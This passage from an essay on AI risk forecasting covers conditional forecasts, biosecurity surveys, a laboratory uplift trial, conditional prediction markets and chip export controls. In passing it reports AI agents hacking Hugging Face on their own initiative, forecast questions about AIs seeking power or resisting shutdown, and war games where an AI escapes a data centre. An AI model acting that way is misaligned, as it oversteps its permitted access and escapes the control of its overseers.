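| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | skeptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
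| An AI heavily influences a democratic election on its own initiative | skeptics | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | skeptics | 5% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| The US and China join an AI safety body that understands extinction risk | skeptics | 15% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't combine exactly.

Each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would not change their forecast at all if the alignment researchers became less worried, so Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning whether this had happened would, on average, widen the disagreement by about 10%. Presumably participants expected that anything that persuaded people they trusted would persuade them too, and were not planning simply to copy their colleagues.

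The METR question reduced the expected disagreement between the groups the most, though only slightly. In the typical pair, the skeptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. A finding that AIs had these abilities would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly at all. No finding by the deadline would narrow it to about 19. The pair's combined probability for the finding was 22%, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that the organisers used, the reduction is about 5%. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where there is no such finding, which nobody can confirm until the end of 2030.

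### The cruxes by December 2026

The question that has most clearly resolved "yes" so far is one that neither group considered important. Participants estimated the chance that AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize Problem or one of a few other famous open problems by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate was 10%, and the skeptics' was 20%. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem met the condition in September 2026, more than three years before the deadline.

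According to their own conditional forecasts, the participants have little reason to change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, even though a forecast about AI's abilities failed dramatically. The concerned group's medians were 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, and the median skeptic gave the question no value. They may have revised their estimates anyway, but nobody appears to have asked them since.

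One of the skeptics' cruxes has arguably come true as well. Its list of power-seeking behaviour includes an AI hacking on its own initiative, which OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the crux also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system afterwards, and stopping one group of agents might not meet that condition. If it does, the median skeptic's estimate should rise from 0.12% to 0.2%, and the median concerned participant's from 20% to 30%.

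The question about METR requires a finding that AIs can do three specific things outside a controlled environment, so the same break-in does not settle it. The question about alignment researchers is also open, though one of the five, Paul Christiano, gave evidence the other way when he warned in November 2026 that AIs could take over within a year. The two questions about superforecasters' opinions depend on surveys in 2030.

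It is less clear whether AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. AIs can now complete very large programming projects when the results are easy to check, but "reliably" and "bug-free" set a high standard. Both groups thought this likely by 2030, at 65% and 70%, so a yes would change their forecasts little. The concerned group said that a no would be more informative and would lower their median to 16%.

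Most of the disagreement would remain whatever the answers to these questions. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. The skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Events in the 2020s can provide only a little evidence about whether the skeptics are right to expect 350 years between AI exceeding human performance and AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future.

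### Early signs that people misjudge their own revisions

Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but their own revisions during the project gave reason to doubt this. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%.

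This is only a partial contradiction. When the concerned group spent longer on one policy question, its median estimates were 18% if the United States adopted at least five of twelve proposed policies and 28% if it didn't. A change in public attitudes is also broader than any single law. Still, a participant who halves an estimate within weeks because of the political response probably hadn't expected politics to affect it so much.

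Forecasts also depended on how long participants considered a question. One question asked about a pair of escalating AI disasters, the second of which would kill at least 100,000 people or do $10 billion of damage. After about ten minutes, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe if this happened was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disaster. A disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. Participants disagreed so much about which effect would be larger that individual answers after the longer period ranged from 6% to 90%.

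The revision a participant expects to make also depends on how they imagine the event. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that, when asked about an AI that "resists shutdown", someone who fears AI will picture it resisting a powerful government, while a skeptic will picture a minor incident that meets the wording. Their answers may therefore differ because they are imagining different events. If the event happens, it will take one particular form, so both may reasonably revise differently from how they said they would.

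### Better questions from interviews

The same institute used value of information to compare its questions with those already on forecasting platforms. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. The interviewers first recorded each person's probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. They then asked which plausible earlier events would change that probability, and which further events would matter if those occurred. This produced a branching tree of conditions, and they wrote 75 questions from the answers.

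Eight superforecasters then rated 13 of these questions and the ten most popular AI questions from two platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. The best, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffective response, was worth 6.3% of an oracle's answer, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Among questions with a deadline of 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For deadlines from 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant.

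The comparison favours the interviews because they were designed to find events that matter to extinction, while people on platforms answer questions that interest them for many reasons. A question about the Turing test may be worth asking even if the answer has no bearing on extinction. Still, the ninefold advantage shows that popularity is a poor guide for anyone who wants early evidence about catastrophic risk. The interviews took a lot of labour, however, and the result depends on eight people who were mostly sceptical of the risk.

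The measure also assumes that forecasters will update as they say. If someone says that an event would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, the question gets a high score, even if they would find a reason not to revise the estimate when the event happened. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether forecasters do update as questions reach their deadlines in 2030. For one forecast about biological risk, the condition came true much earlier.

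### A condition met five years early

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the forecast assuming each of 13 possible advances in AI. The median expert forecast was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if, in early 2026, AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems with experiments. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

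A single forecaster can consistently give both estimates only if they put the chance of the condition at 20% or less, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The respondents did think the condition was unlikely, as most expected AI to reach that level after 2030.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers tested current models because the forecast was so much higher under this condition. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team. According to METR (2026), o3 also outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. The respondents had expected a model to match the top team about five years later than it did. If they still agreed with their conditional forecast, their estimate for 2028 should have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%.

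The experts had also forecast the effect of safeguards, but for a different condition. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their leading models proprietary and protected them against misuse, and large economies required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures together would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI.

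This forecast is useful to a government because it separates a capability that officials may be unable to prevent from rules they can adopt. It does not include an estimate of the risk with safeguards after AI has matched the virologists on the test. Calculating one would require assuming that safeguards work about as well after that point as before it.

### Forecasts before a laboratory trial

An AI that does well on written questions may still not help a beginner in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, studied this in a randomised trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without some of their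 usual safeguards. The main outcome was how many people in each group completed a sequence of three tasks over eight weeks.

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians:

| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
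|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because people who do such work every day forget how hard it is to learn. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI, but it is less clear that they overestimated how much AI would help. Only nine people completed the sequence, four with AI and five without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of about 2.3 implied by the forecasters' medians. Hong and colleagues also combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74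 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not make complex laboratory work easy for beginners in mid-2025, but only weak evidence that AI did not help at all.

### Who revised, and by how much

The 77 forecasters had also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months after the first survey, 65 of them saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, then answered again. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

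The forecasters had separately estimated the outbreak risk for several possible results of a repeat trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of beginners succeeded with AI, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. The 25% scenario assumed that 5% would succeed without AI, meaning a fivefold improvement from AI.

We can compare the actual revision with these answers in two ways. First, the real success rate was about 5%, a scenario for which the forecasters had given a risk of 0.3%, and their final estimate was slightly lower, at 0.2%. Second, they had expected a success rate of 27%, and going from the 25% scenario to the 5% scenario cuts the risk from 0.7% to 0.3%, or by more than half, while their actual estimate fell by a third. They revised in the right direction and by roughly the amount they had indicated, but the comparison can't be more exact than that. The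 scenarios involved newer models, and Parry and colleagues note that one of their charts shows 0.2% where the text has 0.3%, depending on whether it includes the 12 people who dropped out, a difference as large as the whole revision.

The number of people who moved tells more than the median. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate. Subtracting them from the total gives the other 50:

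| | Lowered | Unchanged | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 most accurate forecasters | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Other 50 | 20 | 22 | 8 |

Exactly 40% of each group lowered their estimate. If surprise at the trial had caused the revisions, those most wrong about it should have lowered theirs more often. The groups are small, and a forecaster who was wrong about the trial may have thought it had little to do with outbreaks. But the equal shares suggest that something else also led forecasters to revise, such as seeing other people's forecasts.

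That would also help explain why the estimates were much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute the greater agreement to both the trial's results and the other forecasts. Only the results are new evidence about the world, and the survey can't separate the two effects. Showing the results to all respondents and the other forecasts to only half would have separated them.

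Respondents revised their views on beginners' laboratory skills more than their views on outbreaks. This makes sense, since the trial measured skill directly. An outbreak also requires someone to want to cause one or to have an accident, and then the disease has to spread. Someone who thinks these other steps matter most can change their mind about skill without changing their outbreak estimate much.

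### Why the baseline was still 0.3%

The 77 forecasters gave their first estimate after the trial had started, when o3 had already matched the virologists. The first study's experts had said the risk would be 1.5% if this happened, but the new panel's median was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline.

The studies' different outcome definitions make this harder to explain. The first study counted epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, while the second counted outbreaks with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The second definition includes more events, so it should have produced a slightly higher number.

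The difference in respondents is a more plausible explanation. The second panel had more superforecasters and a separate group of virologists, and no one has published new estimates from the first panel. Estimates also varied widely within the second panel, where a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. With that much variation, two panels of about 70 people could easily have different medians by chance. But chance would have had to cancel a fivefold increase almost exactly, and the larger share of superforecasters may not explain the result either, because in the first study they responded to the condition much as the experts did.

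The forecasters may instead have lost confidence in the test. In the first study, experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI did well on the test, but at 1.25% if AI actually enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. This is a reason to doubt the test, because a good score is only a sign that AI might provide such help and should ordinarily be less alarming than the help itself. The score could be more alarming to someone who worried mainly about trained biologists using AI. The second panel put the risk at 1.3% if half of beginners succeeded in a trial, almost the same as the first panel's 1.25%. The two panels seem to have agreed about the danger of practical help, which suggests that the error was in treating the test score as equivalent to it.

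Hong and colleagues found that strong results on biology benchmarks did not translate into much practical success, which supports this reading. But the second panel gave its 0.3% baseline before it knew that. At the time, its median prediction was that 27% of beginners would succeed with AI, more than twice as many as without it. The panel later linked a 25% success rate with AI to a risk of 0.7%. That scenario had a lower success rate without AI, which may explain part of the gap between 0.3% and 0.7%. Otherwise, the panel's baseline was too low for its own beliefs about what AI could do, and doubts about the test can't explain that.

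The first panel may also have based its 1.5% on broader AI progress than actually occurred. In early 2025, the prospect of AI matching top virologists by 2026 suggested extremely fast progress in general, including in abilities more dangerous than answering questions. A respondent could reasonably have included that progress in the forecast. When o3 passed the threshold, everyone could see which other abilities had come with it. If there were fewer than respondents had assumed, an estimate below 1.5% was justified, even though the condition had been met exactly as written.

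The way the questions were asked may also have contributed. Someone who gives a baseline and then considers 13 alarming scenarios is likely to raise the number for most of them, since leaving it unchanged can feel like failing to answer. The second panel gave its baseline when AI's success on the test was already background knowledge, and many respondents may not have thought of it. The institute's surveys don't show how strong either effect was.

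Doubts about the test explain the most, though probably not everything, because they fit both the odd ranking in the first study and the panels' agreement about practical help. The laboratory trial doesn't settle how serious the danger is. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. Models have also improved since the summer of 2025. The second panel expected only 7% of beginners to succeed with AI in a repeat trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

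The institute could still test the main explanations by asking the 68 people in the first study the original question again before 2028. If they now answered about 1.5%, the two panels simply had different opinions. If they answered 0.3%, they had not revised as they said they would, and the institute could ask each of them whether they had stopped trusting the test, were counting on safeguards or had never thought about their earlier answer.

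## Forecasts that depend on policy

A forecast that depends on policy can change its own outcome, unlike the predictions about Active Site's trial, which could not affect how many beginners completed the laboratory tasks. Governments and companies decide whether to slow AI development, and some of the people making those decisions read the forecasts. Forecasters either exclude a change of policy, assign it a probability, write a separate scenario for each policy, or answer a pair of conditional questions.

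### The no-slowdown clause

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition lets the AI Futures Project forecast how fast AI could advance without also predicting politics, much as budget offices assume that current law will stay in force. The same post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and if that happens, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong.

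A treaty against large training runs would clearly be a substantial deliberate slowdown, and one caused by an electricity shortage would clearly not be deliberate. But if a company held back one model for three months of safety tests, the delay would be deliberate, and a scorer would have to judge whether it was substantial for a forecast about a single year.

A reader who wants an unconditional date also needs to know the chance of a slowdown. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo recorded in July 2026, reports that his group put the chance of a deal between the United States and China like the one it recommends at 5–20%. The chance of any substantial slowdown should be higher, since one government could slow its own companies without a treaty. The estimate also isn't stable, since Kokotajlo soon changed his mind about how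 likely policymakers were to adopt his group's plan, according to Lawfare.

### Policy inside the number, or in separate stories

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave policy an explicit probability, a 70% chance that regulation would not derail progress, so anyone who disagrees can substitute another number. Most unconditional forecasts include policy less explicitly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander considers how long AGI would take to spread through the economy, and much of the probability he gives to more than three years comes from regulation. He does not say what his estimate would be if a government promised not to regulate.

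A forecast that depends on policy may score well even when the assumptions behind it were wrong. Someone who expected very fast progress and a government ban could still score well if progress was slow and no ban came, because the two errors can offset each other.

AI 2027 has two endings, which split late in 2027 when a committee overseeing OpenBrain decides whether to slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the "race" ending first, then added the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They aimed for accuracy in both and intended neither as a recommendation. After such a decision, readers would know which ending to compare with events. But if a government had stepped in a year earlier, neither ending would have matched events.

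The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the central proposal as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries scale up slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the scenario assumes the United States makes good choices and then forecasts how everyone else would react. The scenario therefore still contains forecasts, but they are all conditional on the deal and can't be checked if governments don't adopt it. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year even during the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

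The group's own timelines make the deal harder to reach in time. In AI 2040, the deal begins in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise be fully automated. In July, Kokotajlo's median for full automation was the end of 2028, and by November his group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. On those dates, a deal in 2029 would come too late to prevent that automation. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would now have the United States regulate its own companies first, partly because a breakthrough might happen while the two countries were still negotiating.

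A pair of conditional questions has neither problem, because it gives a number for each policy without needing a story. If policy changes, readers are left with different things under each method:

| Treatment of policy | What readers can score if policy stays the same | What readers can score if policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a change | the forecast | nothing |
| Include a change at some probability | the overall forecast | the overall forecast, but they have no updated one |
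| Write a story for each policy | the events of one story | the events of the other, if policy changes as it describes |
| Answer paired conditional questions | the forecast for no change | the forecast for a change |

### How a conditional market works

Traders can produce such a pair of numbers by betting. Suppose they want to know the chance of a serious AI incident in 2028 if Congress passes a safety law in 2027. An exchange opens one market for the case where the law passes and another for the case where it doesn't. A trader who pays 34 cents for a contract in the first market faces three possibilities:

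- Congress does not pass the law. The exchange cancels the trade and refunds the 34 cents.
- Congress passes the law and an incident follows. The contract pays $1, so the trader gains 66 cents.
- Congress passes the law and no incident follows. The contract pays nothing, so the trader loses 34 cents.

Because of the refund, the trader makes or loses money only if the law passes. At a price of p dollars, the expected profit is

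P(law) × (P(incident | law) − p)

This is zero only when p equals the probability of an incident given the law, so traders seeking profit push the price towards that probability. The second market works the same way, except that the exchange refunds everyone if the law passes.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reaches the same result without a refund. *Conditional Markets*, his slides from 2002, uses the example of moving American troops. For $1, a trader gets two contracts, one that pays $1 if the troops move and one that pays $1 if they don't. The trader can then exchange part of the "move" contract for one that pays only if the troops move and a war follows. If the troops stay, every bet about a war after a move is worthless, but the "don't move" contract pays back the original dollar.

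The formula also shows why prices are unreliable when the condition is unlikely. If the law has a 5% chance of passing and the contract is 10 cents too cheap, a trader expects to make half a cent per contract and must leave the money idle until the exchange settles the market, so few traders will bother. Hanson's slides list thin markets as a potential problem, along with "decision selection bias", which would remain even if everyone traded.

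### Why prices need not measure a law's effect

Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government that would use conditional markets to choose policies. The blogger Dynomight (2025) objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the prices show what tends to happen alongside a decision, which can differ from what the decision causes. Similarly, people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that vitamin D helps only a little, if at all. Anders_H made the same argument about prediction markets in a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

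Suppose there is a 30% chance that the world is alarming, meaning that AI systems are behaving dangerously. In an alarming world, Congress passes the law 60% of the time and an incident occurs 40% of the time. In a calm world, both rates are 5%. The law has no effect, so within each kind of world an incident is equally likely with or without it. Then:

- P(law) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215
- P(alarming | law) = 0.18 / 0.215 = 0.84
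- P(incident | law) = 0.84 × 0.40 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.34
- P(alarming | no law) = 0.12 / 0.785 = 0.15
- P(incident | no law) = 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.10

The markets would show about a 34% chance of an incident with the law and 10% without it. The actual chance is 15.5% whether legislators pass the law or reject it, but someone who took the difference between the market figures for the law's effect would conclude that it more than triples the danger. If the law instead halved the risk in both worlds, the markets would show about 17% with it and 10% without it, so a useful law would still look harmful.

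The 34% is the wrong forecast for a legislator deciding how to vote, but it is still the right one for an insurer who learns only that Congress has passed the law, because the law's passage is evidence that conditions are alarming.

The no-slowdown clause has the same ambiguity. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and governments impose a slowdown in half of the fast worlds and a tenth of the slow ones. Without a slowdown, a milestone arrives by 2028 in 90% of the fast worlds and 10% of the slow ones. If a forecaster imagines that nobody can impose a slowdown, the chance of the milestone by 2028 is 50%. If the forecaster instead considers only the worlds where no slowdown happens, the chance is 39%, because the absence of a slowdown suggests that progress was slow. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts are closer to the first reading, since they describe what would happen if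 development went as fast as is technically feasible. A prediction market that refunds bets if a slowdown happens would follow the second.

The AI Futures Project's war games have a similar pattern. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group had run about 100, most of which begin a few months before AI research is automated and let players do what they think their real counterparts would. After an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre, leaders often agree to shut everything down, but usually too late. Someone who compared the games with and without shutdowns might conclude that shutdowns go badly, even though the incident came before the shutdown.

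In about ten other games, the organisers stipulated at the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to try for a deal. These games went much better on average. This is the fairer comparison because the organisers imposed the agreement, so it could not have resulted from a game being more alarming. It is still weak evidence about the real world, since there were only about ten games and the person playing the AIs often decides whether they are aligned.

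### Attempts to fix the prices

Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that a hidden reason for a decision can distort the price even when the market itself chooses the policy. Traders bet on each coin landing heads, and the exchange flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails, but nobody yet knows which.

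Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for a contract on coin B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, the contract's price will fall and the exchange will refund the trader. If they discover that B always lands heads, the price will rise and the contract will pay $1. The refund protects the trader from the bad outcome, so the trader can pay more than the coin is worth.

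A commenter replied that this works only as long as a trader's own bid won't cause the exchange to flip the coin. A trader about to push B's price above A's has to consider that the exchange will then flip it. On this view, the prices of rejected options are unreliable, but the option with the highest price may still be the best one. The reply narrows the problem but gives no reason to trust the size of the gap between two prices. Dynomight asked for a precise set of assumptions under which the prices would measure causal effects, and nobody in the discussion supplied one.

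In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that people who know what the decision-makers know should be allowed to trade, and that officials should announce the timing of a decision just before they make it. In the safety law example, if insiders' trades revealed which kind of world it was, both markets would show 40% in an alarming world or 5% in a calm one, and the false gap would disappear.

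Randomising some decisions also works. If Congress decided by lottery one time in 20, and the exchange refunded all bets the rest of the time, both markets would show 15.5%. But 95% of bets would be refunded, and few legislatures would agree to pass laws by lottery.

### The record on Metaculus and Manifold

Neither Metaculus nor Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, appears to have published the accuracy of its conditional AI questions. The closest figure is from an old Metaculus analysis of all the AI questions it had resolved, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with numerical ones. The Brier score was 0.207, a little better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The score doesn't show whether people forecast worse when they have to imagine a condition.

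*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* checks whether events on Manifold happen as often as their prices imply. It excludes markets that ended as "N/A", Manifold's label for cancelled questions, so void conditional questions are missing from the analysis and a reader can't tell how many there were.

There appears to be no published count of void AI questions on either site, but one forecast in every resolved pair must be void, and the share is higher when there are more options. In 2024 a Manifold market gave Kamala Harris's chances of winning the presidency with each of several possible running mates. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* calls the market flawed and reports that the commentator Matt Yglesias cited it as a reason for Harris to court Republicans who opposed Donald Trump. Harris chose Tim Walz, so the forecasts for all the others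 became void. Traders had little reason to correct the prices for most of those candidates because they had never been likely choices.

Manifold has also made conditional questions harder to run. In 2024 it planned to stop creators from cancelling their own markets in most cases, because some traders were cashing out profits that a later cancellation would have taken back. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a user who had promised refunds on conditional questions worried that the change would remove a good way to estimate conditional probabilities.

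Even a complete record would take a long time to become informative. If a site asked 100 questions about policies that each had a 10% chance of adoption, about ten policies would be adopted, so it could score about ten forecasts. If each of those forecasts was 34% and exactly right, the expected number of events would be 3.4, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Two events would be no surprise, but two is also the expected number if the true probability were 20%. Metaculus hosts ten AI-risk questions from the interviews by McCaslin and colleagues, which it opened in August 2024. The last date in the set is in 2100.

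### Chip export controls

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggests that the largest betting sites may be asking the wrong questions, and lists better ones. One is whether selling American chips to China would help China win the AI race. Answering it requires estimating the effect of a policy that has changed many times.

In August 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario that predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, and the United States imposed them in October 2022. The government tightened them a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that stayed just within the limits. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a newer chip made for China, and in July it said it would grant them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster,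 November 2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. In early December Congress was considering even stricter controls.

A forecaster's 2024 assumption that "current controls" would continue has since failed several times, sometimes because the United States tightened its export rules and sometimes because it loosened them. A question only about whether the country still has export controls would be too broad to capture these changes, because the answer has been yes since 2022.

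Metaculus ran a tournament on Chinese AI chips to support research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Forecasters predicted whether a frontier Chinese model would appear before 2027, and whether a Chinese firm would order large numbers of domestic chips, or chips from the United States and its allies. As worded in the announcement, the questions weren't conditional on any particular set of export controls, so forecasters had to predict the policy as well as its effects. A low probability for a Chinese frontier model might therefore reflect an expectation of strict controls or doubts about Chinese companies.

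A more useful forecast comes from a company that the rules affect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The condition is clear, but it is stricter than the rule, which requires licences and doesn't ban all access. If Moonshot keeps releasing models on schedule, that might only be because it still has access to some of the chips. The lab also has an interest in how officials judge the rule.

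A forecast can use the wrong input even when the policy stays the same. Chinese labs could rent Nvidia chips in those overseas data centres without importing any, so an estimate of their computing power based on imports would have been too low. Domestic production is another uncertain input. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast of Chinese progress in photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips.

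A forecast based on chips may leave out distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Sources disagree about how much this has helped. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an American official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

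An American slowdown would let Chinese labs catch up quickly if chips alone set their pace, but it would slow them too if they mostly learn from American models. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, although he expects China would catch up slightly during a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably also steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher. Chip controls would not stop Chinese labs from learning from American models or stealing training methods.

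Confounding affects this case too. Washington has more reason to tighten controls when Chinese models are close behind, so forecasters might reasonably expect a shorter lag in futures with strict controls, even if they believe the controls lengthen it. To learn what the controls achieve, someone would have to ask forecasters to suppose that the government had imposed them for reasons unrelated to the lag.

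### Forecasts that change their own conditions

An influential forecast can cause the policy change that it assumed would not happen. AI 2027 had millions of readers, among them Vice President Vance. Boeken and colleagues define a correct forecast in such cases as one that matches the outcome's probability after publication:

F = P(outcome | do(F))

Here "do(F)" means that someone publishes the forecast F and people react to it. Whether any number satisfies the equation depends on how they react.

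Suppose a dangerous milestone has a 70% chance of arriving next year without a slowdown and 10% with one. If officials impose a slowdown whenever the published probability is above 50%, no single published forecast can be correct, just as in the Covid-19 example.

If officials react more gradually, a correct forecast can exist. Let the chance of a slowdown be 0.8 times the published probability. Then

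F = 0.7 × (1 − 0.8F) + 0.1 × 0.8F = 0.7 − 0.48F

which gives F = 0.47. To find that number, the forecaster has to know how officials will respond as well as how AI will develop. The conditional forecasts, 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one, are correct under either reaction, and the forecaster can make them without knowing anything about the officials.

As with Covid-19, the forecast must have no other effect on the outcome, but AI forecasts may well have one. Investors who read that superintelligence is near might buy more chips, and a rival company might work faster, which would raise the 70%. A forecaster could add investment as another condition, but would need four forecasts instead of two, and at least three would be void. Boeken and colleagues also cite epidemiologists who avoid the problem by forecasting only a short time ahead, before new public health measures can have much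 effect. That could work for next quarter's AI revenue, but not for most questions about catastrophe.

The usual scoring rules can also reward a dishonest answer. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and officials will impose a slowdown only if the published forecast without one is above 90%. If the forecaster publishes both numbers honestly, there is no slowdown, and the 70% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21. If the forecaster exaggerates the 70% to 95%, officials impose a slowdown, which voids the exaggerated forecast. Only the honest 10% forecast is then scored, and its expected score is 0.09, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

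Boeken and colleagues prove that forecasters can have the right incentives if their reward combines a suitably scaled proper score with the value of the outcome to the decision-maker. To apply this to AI policy, officials would first have to agree on how to weigh avoiding a disaster against delaying benefits for years.

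## Records from climate science, economics and political forecasting

AI forecasters have only a few years of results to learn from. Climate scientists have published projections of global warming since 1970, and the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has evaluated its deficit projections going back to 1984. Like many AI forecasts, these projections depend on what governments and the public decide to do, and both fields have found ways to score a forecast after its assumptions have failed.

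### Seventeen warming projections

A warming projection combines a climate model with an assumption about how "forcing" will grow. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other drivers cause, and its growth depends mostly on what people emit. The model describes how temperature responds to it. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that even a model with perfect physics would be wrong about today's temperature if its makers had assumed too much carbon dioxide in the air, as some did.

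Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened up to 2017. They first compared each projection's published rate of warming with the observed rate. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten passed, four overestimated the warming and three underestimated it.

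They then compared how much warming each projection gave for a given amount of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in human-caused forcing)

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, so multiplying the ratio of warming to forcing by 3.7 gives the warming in degrees for a doubling. A modeller who had the physics right but expected too many emissions would fail the first test and pass the second. On the second test, 14 passed. Nobody reran the old models, but the ratio can substitute for a rerun as long as warming is proportional to forcing.

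| | Passed after the correction | Failed after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Passed as published | 9 | 1 |
| Failed as published | 5 | 2 |

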